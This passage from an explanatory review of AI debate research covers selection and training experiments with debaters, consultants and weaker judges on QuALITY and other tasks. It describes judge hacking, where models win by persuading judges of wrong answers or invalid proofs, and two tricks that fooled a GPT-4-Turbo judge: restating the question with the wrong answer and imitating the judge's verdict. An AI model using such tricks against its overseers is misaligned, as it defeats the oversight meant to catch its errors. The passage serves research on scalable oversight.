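Valentine's word "moderate" therefore seems about right. The tournament is good evidence about the initial effect of pressure to persuade, which on QuALITY was to make verdicts more accurate. It can't show whether the trend reverses under heavier pressure. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later went further by changing the debaters' weights.

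### Optimizing the proposer and the critic separately

In 2026 researchers at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to test debate rules before committing to a training run. They also changed the game so that a proposer writes its own solution to an open-ended problem and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. In some versions the proposer then writes a rebuttal. A weaker judge estimates the probability that the solution is correct. The proposer tries to raise this estimate, and the critic tries to lower it.

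The proposer tried to solve the problem and was not assigned a wrong answer. Selection favored the attempt the judge rated highest, so a wrong solution would be chosen if it looked better to the judge than the right ones. This is closer to choosing a side than anything in the tournament, although a wrong solution here is normally an undetected mistake, not a deliberate lie. In the rebuttals, however, the proposer was instructed not to concede, which meant defending its solution even when that solution was wrong.

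The researchers measured proposer accuracy, or how often the selected solution is correct, because a developer who trains with debate will end up using the proposer. A judge that rates every solution too highly can still push the proposer toward correct solutions, as long as it rates those higher than incorrect ones.

For each problem, the researchers collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost roughly $500 per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge, usually the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, scored every path through the resulting tree. From the scores, the researchers could calculate what best-of-n would choose for any n without sampling again, and could vary the selection pressure on each player separately.

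The calculation works like this. Rank the N solutions in the pool from the lowest score (r = 1) to the highest (r = N). If best-of-n draws n of them with replacement and keeps the best, then

probability of choosing the solution of rank r = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below r, in which case the solution is never drawn. For four solutions and n = 2, the probabilities from the worst solution to the best are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16.

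Now suppose the judge's favorite among the four is wrong and the other three are right. A random choice would be correct 75% of the time, best-of-2 56% (9/16), and best-of-10 only about 6%. Stronger selection has turned one error by the judge into the proposer's usual answer, which is a simple example of judge hacking.

The critic follows the same rule with the ranking reversed, favoring the critiques after which the judge gives the solution its lowest scores. Each solution's value is its average score under the critic's choices, and the proposer then selects among solutions by that value. A strong critic can change which solution comes out ahead, as in this invented example with two critiques of each solution:

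| Solution | Judge's score after critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average | After the strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The wrong solution has a higher value than the correct one when the critic picks its critique at random, but a lower value when the critic always finds the strongest critique. A best-of-2 critic is enough to put the correct solution ahead, with a value of about 0.53 compared to 0.45 for the wrong one.

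### What the critic added

The main experiment used 28 problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually failed but sometimes solved. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about transforming colored grids), and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check).

Without a critic, optimizing the proposer against the judge raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points, but on the programming problems the proposer won more often and was right less often. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on the programming problems and the formal proofs. On the programming problems and the grid puzzles, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further, and debate did better than letting the proposer think for a comparable number of extra tokens.

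Formal proofs were the exception. When the proposer could give a rebuttal, it won more often but was right less often, which suggests that it was persuading the judge to accept invalid proofs. Extra thinking worked better than debate on these problems. The Lean software can check Lean proofs without a debate, but the same problem could arise in subjects that have no such software. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, another study from 2026, also found that rebuttals helped little on code and logic problems, where most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

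In the experiment, accuracy with a best-of-10 critic was within the margin of error of accuracy with an unoptimized one, and the same was true of rebuttals. The example with two critiques shows why one might have expected a better-optimized critic to help the proposer more, but the researchers suggest that their problems may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too light, for a stronger critic to matter. Small gains would also have been hard to detect, because heavier selection leaves fewer samples for each estimate.

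A follow-up analysis posted with the results attributed a large part of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging. The "unoptimized" critic's score for a solution is an average over many critiques, which removes much of the noise from a weak judge's opinion. Choosing the most damaging critiques added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the apparent benefit of an adversary may therefore have come from asking the judge the same question many times, with a different critique each time.

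On individual problems, the critic's strength could matter a lot. One programming problem asked for the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula that matched the single worked example. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

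The researchers present this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on that case, but the critic's figure is also wrong. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the end of either arm and then four more on average to reach the end of the other. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a miscalculation. Selection had rewarded the critique for giving a definite number, and a judge that accepted this one without checking it might well accept another wrong number when the solution is correct.

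On another problem, none of the critiques contained a working counterexample, so best-of-N chose whichever sounded most damaging, and optimizing the critic made the proposer less accurate. The researchers argue that a debate protocol has to succeed under best-of-N before it can succeed under reinforcement learning. That may not hold here, because training could perhaps teach a critic to find counterexamples it never found in 50 attempts, whereas best-of-N can only choose from the critiques already sampled. The experiment also ran the debaters without hidden reasoning to save money, so the judge saw critics raise false alarms before they reached a real flaw, which made them less believable.

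### Varying the pressure in the pixel game

Another experiment from 2026 used a version of the image game of Irving and colleagues, in which a judge sees only a few pixels of a picture. In this version, each image had 36 cells and the judge saw four. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, an adversary chose two of the four to make the judge doubt the claim.

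The researchers controlled the optimization pressure with quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the top k. With k = 1 it always picks the best option, and with k equal to the number of options it picks at random from all of them. Choosing from the top sixteenth makes no option more than sixteen times as likely as it would be at random, the same cap as best-of-16. Unlike with best-of-N on a language model, the researchers could raise the pressure all the way to perfect optimization, because they could search every possible play.

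The first judge had learned to classify images from random cells and stayed fixed during the experiment. As the consultant grew stronger, its claims became less accurate on all six datasets. The drop ranged from 3.1 percentage points on ordinary handwritten digits to 22.8 on a version of the digits without their simplest statistical cues. In debate, accuracy at full strength stayed within about four points of its starting level and was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than in consultancy. Selection on QuALITY had similarly shown harm from persuasive consultants but not from persuasive debaters.

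But debate beat no optimization by at most 2.9 points. Without optimization, both players choose cells blindly, and the claim is whichever one the judge favors on average over every possible set of four cells. The adversary helped mainly by keeping the first agent away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. As with the critiques in Arcadia's tree, most of the benefit came from averaging a weak judge's opinion.

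When the researchers trained the judge on the kind of games it would evaluate, debate's lead largely disappeared. On the ordinary digits, a judge that was given the agent's claim was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and at most 94.1% in debate. GPT-4-Turbo in the QuALITY tournament resembled the untrained judge, since it had no practice with consultants or debaters and accepted most of what consultants told it. Debate's 22-point lead there might also shrink if the judge were trained on how consultants behave.

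That inference relies on a comparison between very different tasks. A judge can learn a fair amount about which digit an image shows from a few random pixels, so it is hard to do better than the average over random evidence. A few random sentences from a novel rarely answer a question about its plot, so the judge depends much more on someone who knows which passages are relevant.

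## Training debaters to win on reading questions

Training can go further than best-of-N sampling because each round builds on the last. Suppose one argument in 10,000 contains a trick that reliably fools the judge. Best-of-16 sampling could make the trick at most 16 times as common, raising it to 0.16% of arguments. If each round of training had the same effect, a second round could raise it to about 2.6% and a third to about 41%.

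Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved two limits on sampling. The best of n outputs beats a fresh output from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, on the score used for selection. It also stays within log n − (n − 1)/n of the original model in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-16 the limits are 94% and about 1.8, whereas training has no such limits unless the researchers impose them.

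Researchers disagree about how often training produces new strategies. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning. They had the original model write solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that another mathematics model, before training, could solve all 29 of the problems that training seemed to have fixed when given 64 attempts, although much longer training appeared to add some ability.

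Both results suggest that a short training run mostly increases how often a model does things it could already do. This could still cause problems in a debate, since a stock phrase may be enough to sway a weak judge.

### Anthropic's first attempt

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan asked whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. Radhakrishnan left the harder test, whether debate works with models that are scheming against their overseers, as a possible next step.

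In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan gave each debater a single speech. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so they could only rebut objections they anticipated. The two-answer QuALITY questions, hidden story and verified quotations were much the same as in the New York University experiment.

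One model, a fine-tuned version of Claude 2, wrote both speeches, and reinforcement learning updated it on both. The reward for defending answer A was

reward for A = (judge's logit for A) − (judge's logit for B),

and the reward for defending B was the same number with the opposite sign. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before converting its scores into probabilities. If A and B are the only options, the difference equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability for A. With a judge that is 90% sure of A, the speech for A earns about 2.2 and the speech for B loses 2.2. The first runs added a reward from a general preference model, but it turned out to be unnecessary.

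Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, teaching it to predict the correct answer from the two speeches. A "blind" judge learned from the same 1,586 questions without seeing any speeches. The test used 500 other questions.

| Training step | Judge who sees the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The debaters became more persuasive with training, as measured by their Elo ratings, and best-of-N selection raised those ratings further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought the debater was learning to find better evidence for its side.

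The 4.6-point rise in judge accuracy shows that a model can learn to judge debates. It is weak evidence about the debaters, because the rows of the table differ by judge and each figure averages over debaters of every strength. To see whether stronger debaters helped, Radhakrishnan plotted each judge's accuracy against the debaters' ratings and found no strong trend.

Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not capable enough yet, but other explanations also fit. Training may have helped the honest and dishonest sides equally. Each debater gave only one speech, so an honest debater could not answer a false claim it had failed to anticipate. A small effect would also have been hard to detect, because accuracy measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

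Judge accuracy depended heavily on how evenly matched the debaters were. The judge with the most training handled mismatches best, though Radhakrishnan saw clear room for improvement.

In early runs, before the judge was trained alongside it, the debater also learned phrases that tended to persuade the judge. When defending a wrong answer, it conceded that the right one might seem correct "at first glance", then claimed that a closer look favored its own. Best-of-N can't build up a habit like this across questions. Training the judge in parallel solved the problem, perhaps because a judge trained on the correct answers can learn to treat such phrases as signs of a lie.

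That remedy requires questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions without them. Radhakrishnan proposed training the debaters and the judge together on questions with known answers, then freezing the judge and training the debaters further on a new kind of task. The 2023 experiment did not reach the second stage.

### A fixed judge and a small debater

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against a judge that never learned from those debaters' speeches. They used a version of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, that could take in a whole QuALITY story. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. The students in the New York University experiment had written 564 of them, and GPT-4-Turbo debaters that Khan and colleagues had selected for persuasiveness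 had written the rest.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which needed further training before it could supply a useful reward. Its stated probabilities were overconfident, and it agreed with even untrained consultants 72% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,611 debates and consultancies to predict the verdicts and confidence of the people who had judged them. About a tenth of those verdicts were wrong, so the judge was also learning to imitate human mistakes. The researchers took its confidence from the probability it assigned to each debater's name. This measure was well calibrated, so when the judge was 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time.

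The two debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, and then each wrote a second speech after reading the other's opening. Each debater was assigned a side, and its reward did not depend on the correct answer, so the same method would work on questions nobody can answer.

### From the judge's scores to a training target

The researchers trained the debaters with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of its own outputs and makes the better one more likely. To produce the pairs, they had one debater, the target, write two alternative openings while its opponent wrote one. In each of the two resulting versions of the debate, the target wrote two alternative second speeches and the opponent again wrote one. The judge then scored all four finished debates.

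Suppose the judge's confidence in the target's side was 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that followed the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that followed the second. An opening's score is the average over the debates that contain it, so the openings score 0.7 and 0.4. Each second speech appears in only one debate, so its score is the judge's confidence in that debate. The four debates yield three pairs to learn from, one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches.

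The next step turns each pair of scores into a target preference:

P = σ(γC₀ − γC₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C₀ and C₁ are the scores of the two speeches, y₀ and y₁. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ sets how strongly a difference in score counts. With the researchers' value of γ = 7, the openings give P = σ(4.9 − 2.8) = σ(2.1), or about 0.89. The second speeches, which scored 0.8 and 0.6, give σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Standard DPO would set the target to 1 in both cases, because it uses only which speech was better. It would also set the target to 1 for two speeches that scored 0.51 and 0.49, whereas here their target is about 0.53.

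The model's own preference between the two speeches is

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x))]).

Here x is the prompt, which contains the story, the question, the assigned side and the debate so far. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, which is the model before preference training. Each ratio measures how much training has changed the probability of a speech. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model may move from the reference.

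Training then minimizes

loss = H(P, P_θ) + α·L(y_w).

H is the cross-entropy, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ), which is smallest when the model's preference equals the target. L, weighted by α = 0.005, is the ordinary loss for imitating y_w, the higher-scoring speech. It helps keep y_w from becoming less likely along with the lower-scoring speech.

Without that last term, the loss for a pair is smallest when the odds of writing y₀ instead of y₁ have grown by a factor of exp((γ/β)(C₀ − C₁)). For the two openings, this factor is exp(14 × 0.3), or about 67. For a speech that left the judge certain, compared with one that left it undecided, it would be about 1,100. In theory, the objective therefore favors a rare and very persuasive speech far more strongly than best-of-16 does.

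Arnesen and colleagues also tried the log-odds of the judge's confidence as the reward, much as Radhakrishnan had. The resulting debater won 71% of its debates against one trained with standard DPO, but 42% against the one trained on the confidence itself.

### What training did to the debaters and to the consultants

The researchers ran two rounds of this training and tested the debaters on 433 new questions. Against the average debater from the same run, the starting model won 31% of the time and the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model beat the starting model 82.5% of the time.

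Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). A gap that small on 433 questions could not reach such a p-value with one debate per question at each end of training, so the test presumably pools many debates. It is good evidence of a trend on these questions, but weaker evidence of how the result would vary if someone repeated the training. Accuracy also rose with debater strength in a separate training run that used one-speech debates, which is some evidence that the trend is not specific to one run.

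Changing the debaters' weights moved results in the same direction that Khan and colleagues had found with sampling. Since the judge stayed fixed, the improvement must come from the debaters, whereas the source of improvement is ambiguous in Radhakrishnan's table.

Training had no clear effect on judge accuracy for consultants, who argued with no opponent. But the judge sided with the fully trained consultant about 50% of the time, up from 36% at the start. If accuracy stayed near its average of 68%, the extra wins came equally from true and false answers. By the formula for consultancy accuracy, the judge would then have accepted more false answers, about 32% at the end compared with 18% at the start.

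The two kinds of training also changed how the models argued. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model did. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. It became more convincing while offering fewer verified quotations, the only part of its argument the judge had been instructed to trust. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, the amount of quotation had stayed roughly constant during training, which may partly explain why accuracy showed no clear trend, though the two experiments started with very different models.

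To check whether the models had just learned the quirks of one judge, Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the models' speeches. Across versions of the models, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have picked up habits that worked mainly on the judge they trained against, which is consistent with judge hacking. The debaters' result is encouraging, but both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

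### Taking the advantage of debate apart

In ordinary consultancy, unlike in debate, the judge sees only one side, can't compare arguments, and never reads a reply. Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines to separate the effects of these differences. Both used the same trained consultants and changed only how the judge saw their speeches.

In ensembled consultancy, a separate consultant argues for each answer, the judge scores the two cases separately, and the researchers average the results. This corrects for a judge that is generally too trusting or too suspicious. Suppose the judge gives the right answer 80% after hearing the case for it, but 40% after hearing the case for the wrong answer. In single consultancy, the judge would be right the first time and wrong the second. The average is 60%, so the combined verdict is correct.

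In double consultancy, the judge gets both cases together and can compare them, but each consultant writes without seeing the other's case. In a debate, the second speeches can reply to the openings, and the debaters have also trained against an opponent.

| Setting | What it adds to the setting above | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | – | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer | 72% |
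| Double consultancy | Direct comparison | 75% |
| Debate | Replies, and training against an opponent | 77% |

These figures are averages over all stages of training. Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate come from the judge hearing and comparing both sides, without any exchange between the advisers.

Even the last two points may have little to do with debaters replying to each other. When the researchers trained debaters to give only one speech each, the judge was as accurate as with two. A one-speech debate has no replies, so it looks the same to the judge as double consultancy, and any difference in accuracy must come from how the models were trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. In the second half, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with every version of the consultant,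 and the differences were statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultant.

Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet matter much to the judge's decisions. Either the debaters were bad at it or the judge made no use of it. An example debate published with the study suggests that the debaters were bad at it. The question is why a family in a story is travelling together, and one debater answers missionary work while the other answers money. In their second speeches, they accuse each other in almost identical sentences of misinterpreting a character's words, and then mostly restate their own cases.

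The original argument for debate relies on a debater exposing the flaw in a lie. In this experiment, the judge mostly benefited from seeing the best evidence for each answer, and the right answer presumably has better evidence on most of these questions. Seeing the best evidence does not protect the judge when a false answer has the more convincing quotations, and a capable liar would concentrate on those cases.

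Elasky and colleagues later removed the rebuttal rounds from debates about code and logic puzzles and also found no measurable change. But in their setup a critic read the proposer's answer before giving its first opinion, so even the shortened debates contained some refutation. Their result is evidence that long exchanges don't help, while the reading experiments raise doubts about whether the debaters refuted anything at all.

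### The preliminary version, where the baseline did just as well

In July 2024, a few months before the paper, the same team posted preliminary results that looked less favorable to debate. They ran one-speech debates among 16 debaters, which they made by combining two open-weight models with different fine-tuning data and different amounts of best-of-N selection. Only one of the underlying models had gone through preference training. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill, as hoped, but judges were about as accurate overall with double consultancy (p = 0.38 for the difference), and their accuracy there rose with skill in nearly the same way.

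The team was not surprised, because debaters who give only one speech each cannot interact. Still, the result is a reason to interpret an upward trend cautiously. A better model finds better evidence for whichever side it defends, so a judge who sees both sides may benefit even if the models never learned to argue against an opponent.

The final paper partly addresses this by comparing versions of a single model, so that differences in skill come only from preference training. The trend then remained for debaters and disappeared for consultants. However, a significant trend in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, and the consultants' results were noisy. In the one-speech experiments, the consultants' trend was upward for single and ensembled consultancy, though not significantly. The direct comparison of one-speech debaters and consultants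 is stronger evidence that debate training itself helped, because the judge saw the same format and only the training differed.

### How much pressure two rounds supply

These experiments trained both the liar and its opponent against the judge, meeting the second and third of the six conditions. They were the first to do this with debaters that wrote free-form arguments, though the paper used only a small amount of training.

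Best-of-n sampling could also reach the trained debater's 82.5% win rate over the starting model. By the limit that Beirami and colleagues proved, best-of-5 could achieve up to 83%, and best-of-16 up to 94%. The comparison is rough, because a debater gives two speeches and the result depends partly on what its opponent writes. But it suggests that preference training increased the debater's persuasiveness about as much as a modest amount of selection could have, however strongly the training objective favors persuasive speeches in theory.

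The model also had few chances to discover unusual tricks during training. Each round used 7,512 pairs of speeches, so the model wrote about 30,000 speeches for comparison over the two rounds. A trick it used once in 10,000 speeches would have appeared about three times, and one it used once in a million would probably never have appeared. DPO can't reinforce a speech that the model hasn't written. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, to save memory. Doubling the amount of quotation is the sort of change one would expect from such a run, since the starting model already knew how to quote.

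The judge was also harder to exploit than an ordinary one. During preliminary work, the team had found two crude tricks that each raised the error rate of an untuned GPT-4-Turbo judge by ten percentage points. One was to begin and end the dishonest speech by restating the question with the wrong answer filled in. The other was to end the speech with a line imitating the judge's verdict. Fine-tuning removed both weaknesses before the debaters trained against the judge. In later work with reinforcement learning, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came to regard judge hacking as the probable default unless the rules restrict the players.

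The debaters were also weaker than their judge, the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. An eight-billion-parameter model had to fool GPT-4-Turbo, and its only advantage was access to the story. Michael said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that current models were not very good at judging or debating, and that a competitive result would probably take as much investment as developers put into RLHF.

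In the same talk Michael pointed out that these experiments make the supervisor more accurate, while the eventual aim is to train more accurate models. Because debaters were assigned their sides, the experiments provide little evidence about that. The researchers asked the starting debater which answer it would prefer to defend, and it picked the right one 66% of the time, even though it could read the story. On the questions where it picked wrongly, the judge was still right in 65.7% of debates. Training improved judge accuracy on those questions as well as on the easier ones, but the experiment did not test whether training also made the debater more likely to choose the true side.

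## Judges weaker in ability, not only in information

The judges in the QuALITY experiments were at a disadvantage mainly because they didn't have the story, and the experimenters could have fixed this by giving it to them. There is no such simple fix for a supervisor that reasons less well than the system it supervises. For example, someone checking a proof by a much better mathematician may have the whole proof and still not see which line is wrong.

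### Why a hidden story is a poor stand-in

If two debaters disagree about whether a character in a story sailed or flew, one verified sentence from the story can settle the dispute for any judge who can read. If they disagree about whether step seven of a proof follows from step six, quoting step seven doesn't help, because the judge has already read it. The honest debater has to split the step into smaller ones until the judge can follow them, but the dishonest debater can offer a different split that hides a mistake.

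The theory of debate allows for judges who are less able than the debaters. The prime-counting game starts with a claim the judge can't check and ends with a single number that it can. But the judge has to follow the argument to that number, and experiments with a hidden story don't show whether a weak judge can do that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave this limitation as their reason for moving beyond QuALITY in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They expected superhuman systems to outdo people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and doubted that human supervisors would have a tool as convenient as quotation-checking software.

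A small 2026 experiment, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, separately varied the judge's disadvantages in ability and information. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, and the paper's author wrote 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times. The judge was either the same 70B model or an 8B Llama model. Neither judge could read the descriptions, but each could ask a third model with access to them to check a limited number of factual claims. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

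| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With no fact checks, both judges knew equally little about the fictional worlds, so the difference of almost 17 points comes from ability. But the 70B judge's error rate of 1.9% seems too low for questions about a place it knew nothing of, which suggests that the honest side was easy to recognise. In the published example, the right answer cites production figures and a 60% loss of revenue, while the wrong one is vaguer. It would help to know how often the judges could pick the right answer without any debate.

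More surprisingly, a few fact checks made both judges worse. In about 60% of the verdicts that the 70B judge got wrong only after checking, it had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the checker had called the claim false. For instance, it asked whether the text said that a penalty was paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, and the checker answered no. In about 80% of the verdicts that the 8B judge got wrong only after checking, it had confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater. So access to facts isn't enough to close even an information gap, because the judge also needs the ability to tell which facts matter.

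### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine question sets, using about five million calls to language models. They turned every question into a choice between two answers and sorted the sets into three types.

| Type | Question sets | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation as the text | The text, and usually some ability |
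| Closed | MMLU; GPQA without the explanation; GSM8K (grade-school mathematics); PrOntoQA (formal logic); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Only ability |
| Multimodal | MMMU (college-level questions with images) | Nothing, because the judge was the same model as the debaters |

The debaters and consultants were all Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were, in roughly increasing order of ability, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 close together. Each debate had three rounds. For each turn, the debater wrote four candidate arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive.

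Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Earlier evidence that debate beats consultancy with language-model debaters came only from QuALITY. But consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A judge who answers the question without help is a more demanding comparison.

| Judge | Debate against unaided judge, extractive tasks | Debate against unaided judge, closed tasks |
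|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The QuALITY result held up on the extractive tasks with new models and new texts. Even on these tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article, so a weak model used the text better by reading it than by relying on debaters.

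The closed tasks test an ability gap, and the benefit of debate nearly disappears on them. Kenton and colleagues set aside two of the four judges, Gemma 7B because it was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 because the debaters were copies of it, so there was no ability gap. For the other two, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, they report "either small or no benefit". The evidence for even the small benefit is weak, because one p-value of 0.037 among four judges is not very surprising and would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. On the image questions, judges' performance with debate did not differ significantly from their unaided performance (p = 0.11).

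The dishonest debater also had a harder task here than in the QuALITY tournament. On most of the multiple-choice sets, Kenton and colleagues paired the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, whereas Khan and colleagues had used the most tempting wrong answer. A random wrong answer to a science question is often easy to dismiss, which should have favored honest debaters and perhaps also the unaided judge.

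Kenton and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair to debate in another way. Developers train models to answer questions and choose training methods by how well the models answer them, but hardly any training data involves judging a debate. One sign of this is that letting judges reason in writing before their verdict either made no difference to their accuracy or reduced it. The researchers guess that weaker judges ignore the better reasoning in the transcript once they start reasoning for themselves.

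### Where the judges went wrong

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 closed-task debates that the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, which gives a list of invented rules and facts and asks whether a conclusion follows. The wrong answer repeats the correct chain of reasoning but reverses its true-or-false statements.

In 11 of those 12 debates, the judge made a logical error, and the honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw in the dishonest argument. In the QuALITY debates, by contrast, Khan and colleagues traced two-thirds of the wrong verdicts to honest debaters who had picked poor quotations. A more skilled honest debater would fix that, but would help less when the judge can't recognise a refutation that is already in the transcript.

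The other 12 mistakes, from TruthfulQA, had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two more, it steered an inattentive judge toward one part of the question. Only two came from obviously poor debating by the honest side. This is a small sample of mistakes by a single judge that was as able as the debaters. It shows how limited reasoning affects verdicts, but not how the problem grows as the gap in ability between judge and debaters widens.

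Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect, even though honest debaters who were already making the right points could have used the extra rounds to explain them more simply. It also didn't matter whether the debaters spoke at the same time or in turn. However, these debaters had no training in debate and may not have known how to use the extra rounds. In their 2026 training study, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that an additional round could compensate for a weaker judge.

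Using a single argument instead of the best of four also made no substantial difference to judge accuracy, although selection seemed to make the debaters more persuasive. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign, since best-of-N is supposed to imitate training. The test is weak, though, because best-of-4 applies very little optimization pressure, and the debater model did the selecting, so in most debates the arguments weren't chosen for their effect on the judge that would read them.

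### Debaters that argue for their own answer

All of these debaters had assigned sides. Kenton and colleagues also looked at chosen sides, including the open consultancy that Roger had proposed, without running new sessions. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly and treated its answer as its choice. For open consultancy, they kept the sessions in which the consultant was defending that answer. In what they called open debate, the debater defending that answer was the protagonist, and the other debater always had to argue against it.

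In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about as well when its answer was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges sided with the protagonist less often. They were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

That trade can lower judge accuracy while making the judge more useful. Let a be the share of questions on which the model's own answer is right, and let t and f again be the probabilities that the judge accepts a right and a wrong answer. Then

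judge accuracy = a·t + (1 − a)·(1 − f).

In an example with invented acceptance rates, a model is right 90% of the time. With open consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the model's right answers (t = 0.95) and 90% of its wrong ones (f = 0.90), so the judge's accuracy is 86.5%. With open debate, t = 0.88 and f = 0.50, so accuracy falls to 84.2%, but the judge catches half of the wrong answers instead of a tenth. On the extractive tasks, open consultancy was likewise more accurate overall, while open debate was better at catching mistakes. On the other tasks, overall accuracy was about equal.

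For training, the difference between t and f matters more than the total. A judge that accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones rewards both equally, so training does not discourage the model's mistakes.

Roger commented on the forum post for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the failure of open consultancy on wrong answers was no surprise. Roger saw open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and it can't catch a mistake the model also believes. The comment also prompted the researchers to look for bugs. On July 11, 2024, they replaced two of the plots. The main change was higher judge accuracy in open consultancy, so the earliest figures understate its performance.

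These debaters barely meet the condition of choosing a side, because they argued for the answer they would have given anyway. When they chose wrongly, it was an honest mistake. A debater trained to win might instead choose whichever answer is easier to make convincing. Roger wanted researchers to test this by training a consultant to be as convincing as possible, letting it pick its side and seeing whether it defends answers it thinks are wrong. A tougher version would add a small reward for bad answers, to check whether honesty had won only by luck.

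### Whether stronger debaters still help

The most encouraging result on QuALITY was that judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. To test whether this result generalized, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-4. Each debater gave one speech, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged.

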